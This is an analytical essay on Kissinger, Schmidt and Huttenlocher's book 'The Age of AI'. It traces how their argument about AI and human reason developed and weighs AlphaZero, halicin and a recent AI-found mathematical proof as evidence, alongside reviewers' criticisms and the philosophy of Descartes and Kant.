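# The Age of AI (2021) by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and how it extends Kissinger's argument about AI and human reason

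## From Kissinger's 2018 essay to the 2021 book

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the diplomat Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Little, Brown published it in November 2021. *The Age of AI* argues that AI programs now reach correct results in ways people cannot follow, and that this will shake the confidence in human reason that has shaped Western life since the Enlightenment of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Kissinger had published a warning of his own in The Atlantic in 2018, and all three men signed a set of questions there in 2019. The argument changed between the 2018 warning and the book, and reviewers have disagreed about whether the change weakened it.

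### The authors

Kissinger (1923–2023) served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He took up AI in his nineties and admitted that he had no technical training. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then was executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He later headed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress and the Pentagon. Huttenlocher helped found Cornell Tech, a graduate school in New York, before MIT made him the first dean of its Schwarzman College of Computing.

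The collaboration goes back to 2008, when, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021), Kissinger visited Google worried that the company was a threat to civilization. He explained in an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* that one company could supply the public with information and adjust it to what the public already found plausible. He recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that some years later he was trying to avoid a conference session on AI when Schmidt, standing in the doorway, urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that was learning the board game Go. TIME places the session at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual gathering of politicians and executives, but Kissinger wrote in 2018 that it was "three years ago", which points to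 2015. The earlier year fits better because he remembered the program, AlphaGo, as not yet having faced the champions, and it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people, which met every three or four weeks. When he and Kissinger wanted to write up the results, they brought in Huttenlocher for his technical competence, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

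### Machine learning, neural networks and self-play

A programmer who wants to filter junk mail can write rules by hand, such as one that blocks any message containing a certain phrase. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted and a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match theirs, without anyone writing down the resulting rule.

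Nearly all the recent systems that *The Age of AI* discusses are neural networks, machine-learning programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, weighting each by the strength of its connection, and passes on a result. Training starts from arbitrary strengths. The network gives an answer, and the training procedure measures how wrong it is and shifts every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of rounds, the answers are good. The idea is old. Frank Rosenblatt made a neural network in 1958, as Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I.* mentions. But training produces a very long list of numbers, and an engineer can't learn why the network gave one answer and not another just by reading it. Much of what Kissinger and his co-authors say about reason starts from that fact.

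Self-play needs no human examples. The program plays a game against itself, and the training procedure makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The opponent improves as fast as the player does. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess this way from the rules alone. People still supply the rules and decide what counts as winning.

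### The 2018 essay

Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published in June 2018, opens with the Go lecture and then turns to the fifteenth-century printing press. In his account, the press allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace church doctrine, and an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. He thinks the present world order grew out of that change and that a new technology is now undoing it.

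Kissinger argues that the internet had already weakened habits of reflection before AI arrived. Its users, he writes, look things up for some immediate purpose and seldom ask about context or history. Search engines learn their preferences and personalise what they see, until "truth becomes relative". Social media crowd out the solitude in which, he believes, people form convictions worth holding, and politicians under pressure from many small, precisely targeted groups lose the time to reflect. He offers no data for these claims, which are a statesman's impressions.

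He then separates AI from automation. Automation finds better means to an end that people have fixed, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives". This is the weakest sentence in the essay, because people set the objective even for AlphaGo, the case he knows best. Its designers defined winning, and the program found the moves. Kissinger half concedes the point later, when he writes that AI knows only one purpose, to win, and that it will probably win "any game assigned to it".

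Kissinger then raises three concerns. The first is that AI may produce results nobody intended, because it lacks the context that gives an instruction its meaning. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl but produced racist and sexist abuse. Users had goaded it, so Tay illustrates the effect of bad examples at least as well as that of misread instructions. As part of the same concern, Kissinger expects AI to "make mistakes faster and of greater magnitude than humans do", because a system that learns faster than people also goes through trial and error faster. He argues that engineers cannot simply require outcomes to be ethical or reasonable, since whole academic disciplines exist because people fail to agree on what those words mean.

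Kissinger also worries that AI may change human thought and values even when it does what its makers want. People had played Go partly to learn lessons they could use elsewhere in life. When a program that plays only to win beats them, it changes the purpose of the game. He asks whether children should learn values by talking to "untethered algorithms".

His most serious concern is that AI may get the right answer but be unable to explain it. Every civilization has had some way of making sense of the world, he writes, whether religion, reason, history or ideology. He asks what becomes of human consciousness when machines surpass people's ability to explain, and a society can no longer interpret the world it lives in.

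Near the end of the essay, Kissinger suggests that "artificial intelligence" may be the wrong name. He argues that the machines perform "unprecedented memorization and computation", and that people who mistake this for thought, whether they imitate it or just accept its results, risk losing their own capacity to think. His modest practical proposal is a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision.

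### The 2019 essay

*The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic in August 2019, is the first piece on AI that the three men signed together, and it corrects Kissinger's 2018 essay without saying so. It calls ascribing human qualities to AI "out of order" because AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals" and performs well-specified tasks by finding associations between data and actions. It says the revolution is the growing transfer of judgment from people to machines, and it cites Kissinger's essay as having described this, although the essay had described machines with goals of their own.

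*The Age of AI* keeps Kissinger's worry about explanation and compares AI to the oracle of Delphi, the ancient Greek shrine whose priestess gave cryptic answers about the future and left visitors to work out what they meant. It also gives an everyday example. Human drivers creep forward while they wait at a traffic light, and some driverless cars have begun to do the same, though no rule in their programming tells them to. The book asks what purpose this behavior serves, if the cars did learn it, and what else AI might be learning that it does not or cannot explain.

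*The Age of AI* adds two topics, security and companionship. On security, the authors observe that arms control depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has. A state whose AI devises weapons or tactics in simulation would lose its advantage by disclosing them, so it has an incentive to keep them secret. On companionship, they note that millions of homes already have voice assistants, and they imagine children whose main source of conversation and knowledge, from early childhood on, is a device. People may grow attached to such devices, which cannot return the feeling.

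The proposals are also more concrete than a commission. The three had discussed programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, requiring a human in high-stakes tasks such as reading X-rays, and auditing AI systems to correct them where they imitate human values badly. They add that they differ in how optimistic they are about AI, but they don't say how each of them differs.

### What the book changed

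The book has seven chapters. "Where We Are" introduces AI through recent successes, including AlphaZero and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with a neural network. "How We Got Here" covers the history of Western thought about knowledge, and "From Turing to Today" covers the history of the technology. The next three chapters discuss global network platforms (the book's term for services such as search engines and social networks, which gain value as more people use them), security and world order, and human identity. The last chapter is about the future and contains the recommendations. The 2019 article's worry that AI would resemble the oracle at Delphi recurs throughout the book, and its sections on weapons and companions have been expanded into chapters or large parts of chapters.

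The largest change concerns what AI does when it solves a problem. In 2018 Kissinger called it memorization and computation. *The Age of AI* says a trained AI works by a logic of its own, one "that is nonhuman and, in many ways, inscrutable to humans" (quoted in the psychologist Krishna Kumar's review). It also asks whether some "form of logic" exists that people have not reached and perhaps never could (quoted by Kirkus Reviews). This is partly an improvement, since "memorization" was never a good description of AlphaZero, which had no human games to memorize, as Kissinger himself had pointed out. But in 2018 he thought it a dangerous mistake to treat a mathematical process as a thought process, and a reader of the book could fairly ask whether "logic" encourages that mistake. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher show some care about this in *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*,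 their Wall Street Journal article from the month the book came out, where they ask what people are if AI "thinks" and keep the quotation marks around the word.

The claim that AI has a logic of its own concerns how it works and leaves open who sets its goals. A program can pursue exactly the aim its designers gave it by a method they cannot reconstruct. Kissinger did not entirely abandon his 2018 claim that AI sets its own goals, though. He told TIME that an AI weapon sent against one target might decide that something else met the criteria even better. This is more careful than the 2018 wording, because people state the objective and the machine interprets it differently. Schmidt went further and forecast what Kissinger had asserted in 2018, predicting that computers would increasingly set their own agenda over the next 15 years, as Doug Henwood reported in The Nation.

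The advice also changed. Kissinger's essay is apprehensive and consists mostly of questions, while *The Age of AI* recommends partnership between people and AI. A largely favourable review from Air University Press describes the book's ending as a call for humans to define the terms of that partnership. In The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask for a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. The book does not always keep to that course. It warns that where AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it may come to look "perverse or even negligent", which puts the burden of justification on whoever declines.

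Only the proposal for a commission lasted from beginning to end. In 2018 Kissinger wanted a presidential commission. The book's final chapter proposes a national one, and the historian George McCully, in *Can Academics Help Build a Partnership Between Humans and AI?* (2022), takes its purpose to be American competitiveness in AI. The Wall Street Journal article proposes a government-administered body staffed by thinkers from many disciplines, which is much closer to the original idea. By then Schmidt's security commission had already reported and recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI, but the broader inquiry that Kissinger had called for still did not exist.

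### The missing warning

The privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg thought the book had dropped the essay's best point. In "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope," his December 2021 review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he quoted Kissinger's sentence about faster and larger mistakes and wrote that the sentiment was "nowhere to be found" in the book. The book says the Age of Reason replaced an age of faith, so Rotenberg also asked whether a society that accepts Delphic predictions from machines is going forward or back.

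Henwood, writing in The Nation soon afterwards, called the charge "not entirely accurate" but "mostly true". He found occasional "Kissingerian gloom" in the book, and musings on Descartes and on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of civilizational decline. He did not cite a passage about mistakes. Rotenberg acknowledged that The Age of AI warns of AI-driven disinformation and accepts that some restrictions may be necessary.

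Other readers quote further warnings from the book. The Age of AI says that people have come to rely on AI "almost passively", without noticing their dependence, in a line that an interviewer read to Schmidt on PBS (2022). According to The Gospel Coalition, the book also describes a paradox in which a society grows more vulnerable as its digital capacity grows. Tay still appears too, according to Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, whose review in The American Prospect (2021) is the most hostile of all. So the book has plenty of warnings, but they are mainly about dependence, disinformation and war. Rotenberg's complaint still stands for a different warning, that AI will err faster and on a larger scale than people do.

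Both critics suspect that the two technologists diluted Kissinger's scepticism, but Kissinger and Schmidt's public remarks do not show such a clear divide between them. Schmidt told TIME that he had failed to foresee how governments would use the internet to interfere in elections, and that he was very concerned about misuse of AI. In the same conversation, Kissinger said he remained worried but opposed getting rid of the technology.

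Reception was mixed. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in a 2021 review, called the book fascinating. Kevin Roose, in the New York Times, found it "a fairly forgettable entry in the genre", shallow in places and vague in its recommendations. He noted, for example, that it proposes restricting the use of AI to develop biological weapons without explaining how. Yet he commended Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", the belief that people are powerless to change AI's course. Rotenberg and Henwood found nearly the opposite in the same book. Both readings have some support in what the three wrote in The Wall Street Journal, that AI's advance is inevitable but its destination is not.

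## AlphaZero and halicin as evidence of non-human reasoning

The claim that AI has a logic of its own rests mainly on two programs, one that taught itself chess and one that helped find a drug. The argument Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher build on them runs roughly as follows:

1. The program succeeded at a hard task.
2. It took a route that no person had taken.
3. Nobody, its makers included, could say why that route worked.
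4. So the program detected some aspect of reality that people had not detected, or perhaps cannot.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher give a shorter version of this argument in The Wall Street Journal. They write that AI used for one purpose may end up "uncovering previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality", and a few paragraphs later ask what follows if AI "perceives aspects of reality humans cannot". These are different claims, and the argument above supports one much more than the other.

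A discovery can be new to people without being hard to understand. It can also be unexplained, when people can confirm that it works but don't yet know why, or it can be beyond human understanding in principle. Science has always produced new and unexplained discoveries, and they didn't end the Age of Reason. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. *The Age of AI* announces a break with the Age of Reason, but that would require something closer to a discovery people could never understand.

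The Wall Street Journal article gives a third example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and says the model's text meets Alan Turing's standard of behavior indistinguishable from a person's. Even if it does, writing that passes for human is poor evidence that a machine has detected something humans cannot.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The search then follows one line of moves after another from the current position. It favors moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the value of every move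 that led there. After hundreds of these simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most.

AlphaZero trains its network on games it plays against itself. The search usually picks better moves than the network's first guess, so training shifts the network's guesses toward the search's choices. Training also shifts the network's estimates of who will win toward the actual results of the games. The improved network then makes later searches better.

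David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported AlphaZero's results in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and in a fuller paper in Science in 2018. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program that judged positions by rules people had written and tuned. AlphaZero trained for nine hours in all, playing 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised chips. In the preprint's 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. The 2018 match is better evidence because it was longer and used more normal time limits. AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 games and lost 6, examining about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 60 million.

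That last comparison helps the book's argument. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. AlphaZero did not beat Stockfish by calculating more, so it must have judged positions better. (It still calculates vastly more than any person does, so raw power may explain part of its advantage over people.)

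The step about explanation is weaker. An engineer can print the lines that AlphaZero's search examined, and a strong player can follow them and see why a move works. The estimate at the end of each line is harder to explain because the network outputs only a number. Even so, Schut and colleagues mention that chess writers who studied the games by hand had already identified habits such as pushing the pawns at the edges of the board.

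The researchers wanted more than a human reading of AlphaZero's games, because a person who reads the games looks for ideas people already have. Their method searches inside the network for patterns of activity that separate the lines AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected, and it selects for patterns that involve few of the network's units. They call each such pattern a concept, and they kept only the concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games, and another program that lacked the concept had to be able to learn it from examples. The researchers then turned each remaining concept into a set of chess puzzles.

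Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue their attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues call the only plan that keeps the advantage. They conjecture that people learn which ideas suit each kind of position and stop considering other ideas, whereas AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

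So AlphaZero probably did contain chess knowledge that was new to people, and people could learn some of it. Schut and colleagues write, almost in the book's own terms, that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But they tested only four players, and they measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as understanding. They also discarded whatever another program could not learn, so they cannot show that everything in AlphaZero is learnable. A defender of the book could argue that the discarded material includes something truly alien. It may, but nobody has shown that it does, and a failure to teach it would not prove that people could never learn it.

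AlphaZero's success also may not reveal anything about "reality" beyond chess, because chess is a human invention and its fixed rules determine which plans win. Winning doesn't show that the program represents even the game accurately. Schut and colleagues cite work suggesting that small, deliberate changes to a position can mislead AlphaZero.

### How MIT researchers found halicin

Halicin is a more important example than AlphaZero because bacteria, unlike chess, are not a human invention. *The Age of AI* also describes halicin less accurately.

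In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) first exposed the gut bacterium E. coli to 2,560 substances, most from a library of approved drugs and the rest natural products, and found that 120 cut its growth by at least 80%. Removing duplicates left 2,335 molecules, each marked as a hit or a miss, which they used to train a neural network.

The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. It repeatedly passes information between neighboring bonds, so each bond's description comes to reflect a larger piece of the molecule. It then combines these descriptions into a single list of numbers and estimates the chance that the molecule stops E. coli from growing, though it was given no information about how antibiotics work.

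Stokes and colleagues then ran the network on the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 molecules that researchers had investigated for human diseases, and tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules that were new to it. Of these, 51 stopped the bacteria, compared with only two of the 63 it ranked lowest.

But the model ranked halicin only 89th. James Collins, one of the senior researchers, recalled in Bio-IT World's *AI Could Assist in the Quest for New Antibiotics* (2024) that colleagues were "intrigued but unimpressed" because the model had mostly rediscovered existing antibiotics. The team therefore applied its own criteria to the 51 molecules that worked. It wanted one that was still in preclinical or clinical study, different from the training molecules, and unlikely to be toxic. One compound met all three conditions, a possible diabetes treatment called SU3327, which the researchers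 renamed halicin.

Schmidt told the story differently at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021. In his version, the scientists wanted to search 100 million compounds, so they built one network that "generated candidates" and a second that graded how different these were from existing antibiotics. No network generated halicin, which was already in the library. A standard formula measured its similarity to other molecules, and the second network predicted toxicity instead. The 100 million figure comes from a later search of about 107 million molecules, which took four days and led to eight other antibacterial compounds. The mistake is common and also appears in a specialist review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (Sanapalli, Palit and colleagues, 2026).

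The discovery of halicin sounds superhuman mostly because of the size of the search. In The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that finding it without AI would have been "prohibitively expensive", which they equate with impossible. That is a fair description of testing 107 million molecules. But halicin came from a library less than three times the size of the collection that Stokes and colleagues had already tested by hand, so a laboratory could have found it by testing the whole library.

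### Why halicin works and why the network ranked it highly

At the same Council on Foreign Relations event, Kissinger interrupted Schmidt to say of the researchers, "But they didn't know why." He added that they could not have constructed the drug without AI. But chemists had described the compound by 2009, and the 2020 paper that announced halicin as an antibiotic also proposed how it kills bacteria.

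Stokes and colleagues reached their explanation by ordinary laboratory reasoning. They first tried to breed resistant bacteria, whose mutations might have pointed to the drug's target, but none had appeared after 30 days. They then looked at which genes E. coli switched on and off when exposed to halicin. Genes for movement became less active, as earlier researchers had seen when the voltage across a bacterium's membrane collapses. A bacterium maintains a difference in charge and acidity across that membrane and uses it for energy. If halicin destroyed the difference in acidity, its strength should change with the acidity of the surroundings, and it did. A fluorescent dye that responds to the membrane's voltage also gave the result they expected. They suggested that halicin binds iron before it acts on the membrane.

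None of this explains why the network gave halicin a high score. Stokes and colleagues compared their network with five other models, and four of these ranked halicin far lower, between 273rd and 1,987th, so the way their network represented molecules made a difference. The comparison doesn't show which features raised halicin's score. The network had no data about membranes or acidity, and it could have ranked halicin highly because parts of halicin resembled parts of molecules that had worked.

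Kissinger's "why" conflates these two questions. The biological question had a good provisional answer almost two years before he spoke. The question about the network did not, but it concerns a piece of software, and leaving it open gives no reason to think that some feature of bacteria is hidden from people. The network learned a statistical link between chemical structure and the growth of E. coli.

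Halicin would look unusual to a chemist, but not alien. Its nearest relative among antibiotics, metronidazole, scores only about 0.21 on the similarity scale that Stokes and colleagues used, where identical molecules score 1. But halicin, metronidazole and another existing antibiotic, nitrofurantoin, all carry a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) on a five-membered ring, according to *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology*.

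### Halicin since 2020

In the first animal tests, Stokes and colleagues infected wounds on mice with a strain of Acinetobacter baumannii that resists the antibiotics doctors generally use against it. After a day of treatment with halicin, five of six mice had no detectable bacteria, while untreated wounds were heavily infected. Halicin also cleared the gut infection Clostridioides difficile from all four mice that received it, and it worked faster than metronidazole, a standard treatment.

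Later tests are harder to interpret. Microbiologists measure an antibiotic's strength by the lowest concentration that stops growth, so a smaller number means a stronger drug. Stokes and colleagues found 2 micrograms per millilitre for their laboratory strain of E. coli. El Belghiti, Hammani and colleagues (2025), in *Halicin*, found 16 for another strain. They also tested 18 drug-resistant samples from a Moroccan hospital, and 17 required 32 or 64. The other, Pseudomonas aeruginosa, grew even at 256, though Stokes and colleagues had already found halicin ineffective against that species.

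By contrast, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*, needed only 2 to 4 micrograms against ten hospital strains of MRSA. Both groups also tested the same reference strain of Staphylococcus aureus, and one got 2 while the other got 32. This sixteenfold gap suggests that laboratory methods account for much of the disagreement. Kao and colleagues also describe less encouraging results from other researchers, including a test on laboratory-grown human skin in which halicin alone failed to clear the infection, and signs of harm in mice given a high dose for 90 days.

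All of this evidence comes from cultures, tissue models and animals. El Belghiti and colleagues write that the drug's behavior in humans remains "poorly understood" and ask for studies of dose and toxicity before anyone uses it clinically. Five years after its discovery, halicin was promising but not yet a medicine. This does not refute the book, which needed only a surprising discovery, but it somewhat weakens the first premise, since a drug ultimately succeeds by curing people.

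Researchers have begun to build antibiotic models whose predictions can be explained. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (Guzzi, Defilippo and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wong and colleagues, who tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus* and trained networks on the results. They then identified the parts of each molecule responsible for a high score, and these parts led them to a new class of antibiotics that worked in mice.

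Guzzi and colleagues also found a reason for caution when they trained several models on the same task and compared the 20 chemical features that mattered most in each. The overlap was equivalent to two models sharing about 14 of their 20. If equally good models rely on partly different features, a chemist can't take any one model's features as the truth about the drug. Their model was also very good at finding known antibiotics in a library of about 400,000 natural products, but mainly ones that resembled its training data. Collins had seen the same thing in 2020. A program that mostly recovers variations on its training data is weak evidence that AI can reveal hidden aspects of reality.

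### The microscope objection

Rich Heimann, the chief AI officer of a cybersecurity company, rejects the argument at an earlier step in *The age of AI-ism*. He sees both examples as achievements of human problem-solving, in which people found and framed the problems and solved them with the technology available. He writes that nobody says a microscope can see or credits it with a discovery.

Halicin fits this better than he seems to have realised, since he does not go into the details. People decided what to measure, chose the training molecules, set the criteria that moved one compound up from 89th place and worked out the mechanism. AlphaZero fits less well because its designers supplied the rules and the learning method but none of the chess judgment, and they couldn't have told a grandmaster to retreat the queen.

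Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could also reply that people using a microscope judge for themselves what it shows. A network's user instead receives a conclusion, such as that a molecule will work or that a move is best, and has to decide whether to accept it without seeing the reasons. This seems to be a real difference, but one in how people should check the result. Stokes and colleagues checked their network's results by testing 99 molecules on bacteria in dishes.

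The comparison with microscopes partly supports the book's argument, because microscopes did reveal previously imperceptible aspects of reality, including bacteria. Heimann's point is about who deserves the credit, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could accept it in full and still say that AI reveals new things. But the comparison gives them no example of something that must stay beyond human understanding, because people went on to understand what the microscope showed them.

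### A proof that people can read

Schmidt gave the boldest version of the claim at the Council on Foreign Relations. He imagined a computer that solves the physics of dark matter and dark energy in a way that "humans cannot understand". People would know they had the solution but not how the machine had reached it. In 2021 this was a thought experiment. Something close to a test is now possible in mathematics, where AI programs have begun to settle problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

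One of these is the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. In ordinary matrix algebra, with complex numbers and two or more dimensions, a linear operator always maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero vector and the whole space. The answer is no, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The post describes a five-page paper, signed by Anthropic's model Claude and posted by the company on December 2, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it,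 and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This is a far stronger example than halicin of a discovery new to people, because mathematicians had been looking for the answer for decades, whereas nobody had tested halicin on bacteria before. It also counts against the idea that such discoveries must lie beyond human understanding, since Anthropic's researchers checked and confirmed the argument.

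Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could reply that mathematicians accept a result only when it comes with a proof, so an AI has to put its discovery into a form that people can use, while medicine and war have no such rule. They could add that a proof need not show how its author found the idea, just as the chemistry of halicin does not show why the network ranked it highly. That is true, but human mathematicians often can't say where their ideas came from either, and their colleagues still judge the proof.

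A better example for Schmidt would be a proof millions of lines long that a computer had checked but no person could summarise. People would then know that the theorem was true but not why, which is nearly the opposite of their position with a five-page argument that researchers have confirmed.

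## What the book says about knowledge and human identity

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher draw two conclusions from programs like AlphaZero and tend not to separate them. The first, about knowledge, is that people explained the world first by faith and then by reason, and AI now gives them correct results without an explanation. The second, about identity, is that if people define themselves by their ability to think, and machines think too, people will need another account of what they are.

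Either claim could be true without the other. A chess program that explained every step of its reasoning in plain English might still trouble someone who had taken pride in human cleverness. A machine that forecast earthquakes perfectly, without anyone being able to tell how, would upset seismologists, but if nobody regarded it as thinking, it would give nobody a reason to wonder what a human being is.

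### From faith to reason to AI

The book's second chapter gives the history behind the claim about knowledge, from Greece and Rome through the Middle Ages and the Renaissance to Immanuel Kant, according to Thomas Hemphill's review for the Journal of Markets & Morality. In The Wall Street Journal in 2021, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher defined reason as the ability to "investigate, understand and elaborate". They think AI now investigates for people but leaves them without understanding. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that on some issues people now begin with "the end of the process". Scientists used to reach a result by forming a hypothesis and testing it, whereas someone who uses AI gets the result first and may never learn the steps that led to it.

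This history oversimplifies faith, which also explained things. A medieval priest who said that God had sent the plague as a punishment was giving a reason, though a bad one. An answer with no reason would therefore differ from both earlier ways of knowing, and it isn't quite right to call it a return to faith, as some critics do. People can also test many of AI's answers, which they could not do with the priest's.

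### A child whose best friend is a machine

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask in The Wall Street Journal what will happen to a child's friendships and emotional development if the child comes to see an AI assistant as a friend. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt imagined parents buying a toy bear with AI inside that becomes their child's best friend. The bear then learns something false, or something the parents don't allow. He said, "No one knows how to solve this problem."

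The child and her bear offer a small example of the claim about knowledge. Suppose she is five and asks the bear why the sky is blue. Its answer may well be better than her father's. But when her father hesitates, admits that he isn't sure and looks it up, she learns that answers come from somewhere. If the bear always replies at once, she may come to think that knowing something just means having heard it.

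The claim about identity is less convincing. This child has never lived in a world where only people talk, so a talking machine doesn't diminish her idea of herself. The crisis affects adults who grew up with the older view. A companion that never gets bored or needs anything might prepare her poorly for human friends. That concern is serious, but developmental psychologists would have to assess it, and it doesn't depend on whether the bear thinks.

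The book's advice on children may be hard to reconcile with the bear. According to Rotenberg, the book warns parents who "want to push their children to succeed" not to limit the children's access to AI.

### Descartes and the thinking self

The claim about identity draws on René Descartes. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write in The Wall Street Journal that his maxim "I think, therefore I am" has guided the Age of Reason for 300 years. In the book, they ask who people are if AI "thinks, or approximates thinking", and say that the AI age "needs its own Descartes".

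Heimann objects that Descartes was proving that he existed, not saying what a human being is. Descartes set out to doubt everything he could, including his senses and body. He could not doubt that he was doubting, and he had to exist in order to doubt. A thinking machine would not undermine that argument. Heimann adds that Descartes would not have accepted that a machine could think, because he held that the mind was not mechanical.

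Heimann is right about the maxim, but other passages in Descartes suit the book better. In the *Meditations* (1641), once he is sure that he exists, he concludes that he is a thing that thinks. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he offers two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look like one. The machine could never reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and although it might do some things better than people, it would fail at others. Language models now pass the first test, so a follower of Descartes would have to grant them minds or give up the test. This dilemma poses the identity problem more strongly than the maxim alone does.

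Heimann's other objection is that people are much more than reasoners. He asks why love or rage would not prove a person's existence just as well as thought. In a later version of his review, TechTalks' *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration* (2024), he cites David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, and Martin Heidegger, who thought that defining people as reasoning minds left out most of living in the world. He also asserts there that even large language models cannot reason. That claim is much less plausible now, given the mathematics they have since produced, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

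Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could answer that they are describing the special role modern societies give reason in deciding what is true and who is competent, without reducing people to it. Hemphill reports that in their chapter on identity they worry about people accustomed to a "monopoly on complex intelligence", and about work, which gives many people a sense of purpose as well as an income. A radiologist who loses her job to a program may find little comfort in being able to feel emotions such as rage.

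Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also offer people a basis for identity other than reason. In The Wall Street Journal, they recommend shaping AI with human values, including "the dignity and moral agency of humans", as a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. A moral agent is someone who can be held responsible for what they do. This is a promising basis for identity because people don't lose their dignity when a machine outperforms them.

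Mark Mills, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, is unimpressed for a different reason. In *‘The Age of AI and Our Human Future’ Review*, he writes that the question of human identity has come up since "the dawn of machines", and he expects human thought and identity to "endure and prosper". The reviewer for Air University Press similarly found that the book's historical examples don't show that AI differs from earlier revolutionary technologies. Mills also argued that AI is narrow, so a program that drives a car can't read a pathology slide. General-purpose models have weakened that argument, but his point about history still holds.

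The best reply to Mills is that when engines surpassed human muscle and calculators surpassed human arithmetic, people could still say that their real gift was judgment. If AI takes over judgment as well, it is less obvious what they could claim instead. Human identity may also have survived earlier machines because people kept revising it, which is what the book asks them to do again. But if they have revised it many times before, AI looks more like the latest episode in a long series than the start of a new epoch.

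### Kant and the question of two realities

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the mind supplies space, time and the idea of cause, and uses them to organise whatever the senses deliver. People therefore know things only as they appear to human minds, not as they are in themselves. In the book's version, which Hemphill quotes, the mind "filters, structures, and distorts" everything people know, even when they try to reason purely. Kirkus Reviews dismissed the book's discussion of the thing-in-itself as padding.

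Kant's idea does support part of the book's argument. If human knowledge passes through a human filter, a machine with a different filter might know the world differently. Kant allowed for this, since he said that people cannot judge whether other thinking beings are bound by the same conditions. But he gives no support to the idea that AI might know reality itself, because a machine with its own filter would know only how things appear to it. The book says that AI may explore aspects of reality that people "may never directly know", a phrase Kumar quotes, but people already study things they don't know directly, such as electrons.

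*The Age of AI* asks whether people and AI approach the same reality "from different standpoints, with complementary strengths", or perceive two "partially overlapping realities", one that people work out by reason and another that AI works out by algorithms. John Sutherlin, a political scientist who reviewed the book for *Joint Force Quarterly*, disliked most of it but thought it worth reading for this question.

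The book's examples support the first option. AlphaZero worked within rules that people had given it. The network that identified halicin learned from measurements people had made, and it received molecules as atoms and bonds, which is how chemists already describe them. Researchers then tested its predictions on bacteria in dishes.

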